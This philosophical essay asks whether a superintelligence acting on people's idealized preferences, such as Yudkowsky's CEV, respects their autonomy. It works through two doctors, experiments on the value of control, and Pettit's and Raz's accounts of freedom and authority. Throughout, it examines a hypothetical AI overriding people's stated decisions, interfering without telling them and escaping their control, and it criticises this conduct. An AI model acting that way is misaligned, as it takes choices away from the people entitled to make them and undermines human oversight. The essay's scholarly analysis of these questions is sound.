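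In an example that takes the reply as far as it can go, he imagines that the system learns to predict people successfully, and then predicts that they would not want a mere machine without an immortal soul to predict them. It should then shut down without doing harm. The machine would give up its project because of this wish, but it could discover the wish only by predicting people, which is what they would not want. Ana could make a similar complaint about a machine that searched her mind to find out whether she objected to the search, when a person in its place would normally ask first.

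Yudkowsky says he would owe a CEV no agreement because he needs to make his "own decisions" so that he can someday grow up and vote. Like Mill, he thinks people learn to choose by choosing. He wants a CEV "that will shut up and help", because he suspects that one that argued with people or showed them its reasoning would hurt them. They might stop inventing their own philosophies and consult their volitions instead.

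For Ana, this would rule out honest advice, which has so far looked like the most respectful thing the superintelligence could do. Silence also respects her if the superintelligence leaves her career alone. But if it changes her prospects without telling her, she can't make the decision herself or object to it.

### What people will pay to decide

Economists have tested whether people value making decisions for its own sake. This is hard to measure because people usually expect better results when they decide for themselves. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014) separated the two motives. Participants could keep control of a project or hand it to an agent, and each stated the least effort from the agent that would make handing it over acceptable. Their answers identified two gambles that they treated as equally good, one with control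 and one without. Later, the same participants put a price on each gamble when neither involved any control. On average, they priced the gamble that had come without control 16.7% higher. They had apparently been accepting worse gambles to keep control.

In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. The researchers separately asked participants to estimate their own and their partner's chances of being right. If participants had cared only about money, these estimates would have led them to bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

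These results support the claim that people want to decide for themselves, but they do not show that the wish is strong enough for Ana to keep her decision. In the earlier example, handing it over was worth 99 to her and deciding for herself was worth 70, not counting the value of choosing itself. If she would give up 15% of the 99 to keep control, deciding for herself would have to be worth at least about 84, so she would still hand the decision over. If honest advice raised the value of deciding for herself to 95, she would keep it. However, the bets in these experiments were small, and people may give up a much larger share, or a smaller one, to control a career than to control a quiz bet.

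People also seem willing to hand personal decisions to current AI systems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for ones that could distort users' view of reality, lead them to value judgments that were not really their own, or encourage them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Some users had Claude write entire personal messages and apparently sent them unchanged. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm.

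A person could pay to keep control of a bet on a quiz and still let an AI assistant write a letter to her husband. The experiments on control held the likely outcomes fixed, but someone who asks an assistant for a letter may expect a better letter or just want to save effort. So there is good evidence that many people value deciding for themselves, and also evidence that they will give it up when help is easy to get.

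None of this shows what participants would want on reflection. A participant who learned how much control had cost her might call her choice a mistake, or say control was worth the money. Researchers could show people the cost and offer them the same bet again. That would test the effect of only one more fact, and a fully informed person would know far more.

The respect ground also doesn't depend on how much people enjoy choosing. Someone who finds decisions tiresome has the same authority over her career as someone who loves making them.

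### Two doctors

Suppose Ana's idealized self would want her to make the choice herself, even though she is about to leave. Suppose that Marta, a doctor at the same hospital, has also decided to leave and compose, and insists that the choice is hers. A fully informed Marta would stay. She would also want someone to stop her actual self from leaving, because she would see the actual Marta's insistence on deciding as mere pride.

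Under this reply, the superintelligence should let Ana go and keep Marta, though both women have said the same thing and claimed the same authority. It treats them differently because of a result in its model. Ana may decide only because the superintelligence has found that her idealized self would allow it, and her claim would not have helped her if it had found otherwise. Marta's claim does not help her, because the superintelligence decides whether she may choose for herself.

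Yudkowsky's procedure could remove the evidence that Marta objects. Before working out Fred's volition, it determines whether Fred would want a particular desire to count. If Marta would disown her wish to decide for herself, the procedure could leave that wish out at this step, and nothing would weigh against keeping her in medicine.

A defender might ask whether Marta also has a preference about who should decide whether she chooses for herself. The superintelligence could consult her idealized self about that, and then about who should settle that question. But each answer would come from its model of her, so the actual Marta would never settle any of these questions.

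Saying that Marta's idealized self has given up the decision on her behalf doesn't help either, because that is only hypothetical consent. Real people sometimes hand over control of their choices. Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher who writes about freedom, describes an alcoholic who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. The friend who refuses to return it that evening is following the man's own instructions, whereas Marta has given no such instructions to anyone.

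Even if few people are like Marta, Ana also has a reason to worry about Marta's treatment. Ana is free to leave only because she differs from Marta in a way she cannot check.

### Freedom by the machine's leave

Pettit thinks that this kind of dependence is itself a loss of freedom. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) explains his view with the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave has negative liberty, but Pettit holds that he is unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked. In Pettit's terms, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere "with impunity and at will" in some of the other's choices. Berlin objected to closing every door but one, and Pettit adds that people are not free even when every door is open if a doorkeeper could close the doors with little effort or penalty.

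The superintelligence can interfere with Ana's career, and she cannot hold it accountable for doing so. Its defenders will deny that it can interfere at will, because its design ties it to her idealized preferences. Whether that tie keeps it from dominating her depends on which of Pettit's tests we use. In *Republicanism* (1997), he held that power is not arbitrary if something forces it to track the interests and ideas of the people it affects. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he held that someone escapes domination only if she controls others' power to interfere with her.

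An accurate superintelligence might pass the 1997 test. If its builders had made it able to act only on people's idealized preferences, it would track people's interests more reliably than any government bound by a constitution has. But the test also covers people's ideas. If these include Ana's current view of her own interests, a machine that forbids her to leave ignores her ideas even though it follows her interests.

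The superintelligence would fail the 2012 test unless Ana had some control over it. To control it, she would have to be able to do something it had to obey, such as refuse, and its knowledge of her doesn't give her that power. A defender might reply that she has control because the contents of her mind determine what the machine does. But a patient's blood pressure can determine how much of a drug a pump delivers without the patient controlling the pump.

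Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend negative liberty against Pettit, argue that how free someone is depends on how likely others are to interfere, not on whether they could. On this view Ana is free to leave, since the superintelligence is certain not to stop her. She also escapes some of the usual effects of living under a master. Hamilton describes someone who praises a belligerent spouse to avoid their temper, but Ana gains nothing by flattering a machine that already knows what she would want.

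But Ana doesn't know she is safe. Until she tries to leave, her position looks the same to her as Marta's does to Marta, and she may put off resigning for fear of finding out. For Marta, interference is certain, so even Carter and Kramer would say she is not free to leave.

Another objection is that a machine cannot be a master because it has no will. Sparks and Jayaram, whose article *Rule by Automation* (2022) Hamilton discusses, argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination because algorithms have no intentions, leave officials less discretion, and aren't affected by hunger or bad moods. This is plausible for a fixed formula, such as one that sets a tax bill, but a superintelligence that judges each person's life separately has far more discretion than any official. Sparks and Jayaram also hold that an algorithm reduces domination only if people have some control over those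 who use it. If a bank uses one to decide on loans, for example, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that customers can challenge the decisions.

Yudkowsky allows some control before CEV begins. Besides relying on the Last Judge, the programmers may switch the system off themselves, but they may not steer it. He thinks a last decision must come at some point, after which the system would run irrevocably and the programmers would have no special role. From then on, he writes, the rules change if people scream, or in advance if people would predictably scream later. Responding to actual screams would give people some influence, but the extrapolation could still outweigh their objections, so they would lack the final say that Enoch calls sovereignty.

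### Matters that people should decide themselves

The philosopher of law Joseph Raz gives a reason to protect Marta's decision that doesn't depend on her idealized preferences or her control of the machine. He argues that an authority is legitimate only if following it would help people act on their reasons better than relying on their own judgment would. A superintelligence would meet this condition in almost every case. But in a 2006 article, *The Problem of Authority*, Raz adds a second condition, that acting correctly on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself.

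Drug doses meet this added condition. If a machine calculates them better than Ana does, she should follow the machine, and her patients would have good reason to complain if she insisted on doing it herself. Choosing a husband or a vocation plausibly doesn't meet it. A matchmaker who was always right could give excellent advice, but being right would not give her authority over whom anyone married. An accurate superintelligence would choose well, but choosing well may not be what matters most in such decisions.

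Raz's condition protects Marta as well as Ana because it depends on the kind of decision they face, not on whether they would endorse making it. The superintelligence's defenders could adopt this condition and say that an accurate machine would know which decisions belong to people and leave those alone, whatever their idealized selves preferred. This answers the respect ground better than including autonomy among Ana's preferences does. But it would change the defenders' proposal, because the machine would sometimes refuse to act on idealized preferences even when it knew exactly what they were. Pettit would still object if the machine alone decided which decisions belonged to people.

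### Designs that keep actual consent

The simplest way to leave decisions with people is to have the superintelligence only give advice. Developers already ask something similar of current systems. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues 2026), which describes the values and behavior the company wants from Claude, asks it to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then attempt the fix the user's way. It should also avoid making too many assumptions about what users "really" want.

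An advice-only superintelligence gives up the good it could have done for people who hear its advice and still choose badly. That loss was only 4 points in the earlier example, but it could be enormous for someone determined to ruin herself.

A veto would let the machine do more. It could tell Ana that it will withdraw her application unless she objects within a week. This would help people who want to act but never get around to it. But the machine would have to give up every plan that works only if she doesn't know about it, such as the well-timed promotion.

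Treating silence as permission is dangerous. If Ana receives fifty such notices a day, she will stop reading them, and the machine will run most of her life without her deciding anything. A veto therefore suits small, reversible matters better, and she should first have agreed to receive proposals this way.

People might also have a right to leave the system. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that many groups adapt AI systems to their own values, and that groups be able to "freely fork and exit", that is, make their own version or leave. Users could also choose among competing sets of values instead of accepting the developer's. The paper, some of whose authors work at large AI companies, argues that any central attempt to define the good life will collapse into paternalism or authoritarianism, because the relevant knowledge is local and widely dispersed.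 A superintelligence with a model of everyone would have that knowledge, which would weaken the argument, but people would still have reason to want a way out.

If Ana left, she would lose the machine's warnings along with its interference. A community could also pressure members who lack the means to leave, and its children would not have chosen its values. If a superintelligence set the background rules for all humankind, Ana would have nowhere to live outside them, and the right to leave would be of little use.

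The superintelligence could also disclose its predictions only when people ask. This would partly address Yudkowsky's worry that people will rely on their extrapolated volitions instead of thinking for themselves, because Ana could make up her mind first and ask later, or never ask. But people who don't know they are making a mistake may not think to ask.

The superintelligence could offer Ana its forecast, but if it made such offers only to people it disagreed with, she could infer the forecast from the offer alone. It could avoid this by making the same offer to every doctor who was about to resign, including those who would still resign with full information.

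Ana could also authorize some interference in advance. Like the man with the drinks cupboard, she might ask the machine to hold her resignation letter for a month and return it only at a week's notice. She would give up the freedom to resign on impulse. The arrangement would hardly restrain her if she could cancel it at any moment, but she would be permanently bound by her earlier decision if she could never cancel it. She would need terms somewhere in between, which she could choose herself. Marta could refuse the same arrangement and keep her letter.

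Each of these designs needs some way to stop the superintelligence from setting it aside. If the machine honors Ana's veto only because it thinks she ought to have one, it is still Pettit's doorkeeper, so someone else has to be able to enforce the limits. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning. The company says this is because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, and it presents the priority on oversight as suited to the current period of AI development. This is the fallibility ground, and it would weaken as models became more reliable. The priority on oversight also gives control mainly to the people responsible for overseeing the model, so Ana would depend on them as well as on the machine.

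### Reliance that people would endorse

Anthropic does appeal to idealized preferences when it discusses how much people should rely on Claude. The constitution describes acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. The situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

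This standard also deals with the reverse of Marta's problem. Suppose Paul happily lets an assistant make all his decisions, although on reflection he would want to make more of them himself. If the assistant refused to answer until he had decided alone, it would override his actual wish to protect his independence. In the example of emotional support, Claude gives the support and encourages the person to have other sources of it too. Used this way, the standard limits the habits an assistant may encourage and leaves people free to ask for what they want. But Paul may go on relying on the assistant more than he would like on reflection.

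The assistant also has to guess what Paul would endorse, usually from a few conversations, so it applies Anthropic's standard without the accuracy we have granted the superintelligence. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always match the document's ideals.

Laukkonen and colleagues rely more on what people actually authorize. They compare an AI system to a lawyer or doctor whose client benefits from expert judgment but keeps the final choice. They contrast "consented guidance", in which people choose to have a system help them act on their own deeper goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. They say their approach differs from CEV because it does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a single coherent endpoint.

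But in discussing how to train such systems, *Positive Alignment* suggests that models should, when needed, resist short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. The word "stated" ties this resistance to something the user has said, but that would not settle Ana's case. Suppose she told her assistant at twenty-five that medicine was her life's work, and now tells it that she is leaving. The assistant has to decide whether her new wish is a passing impulse or a new long-term goal. The paper leaves open when an AI may constrain or resist what a user wants, and who has the standing to define flourishing.

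The assistant could ask Ana which statement she stands by. If she says that she has thought about it and is leaving, the assistant should follow that statement, unless she earlier authorized it to hold her back and set the terms. This means it won't stop her from making a considered mistake, even when her earlier words would have supported stopping her.
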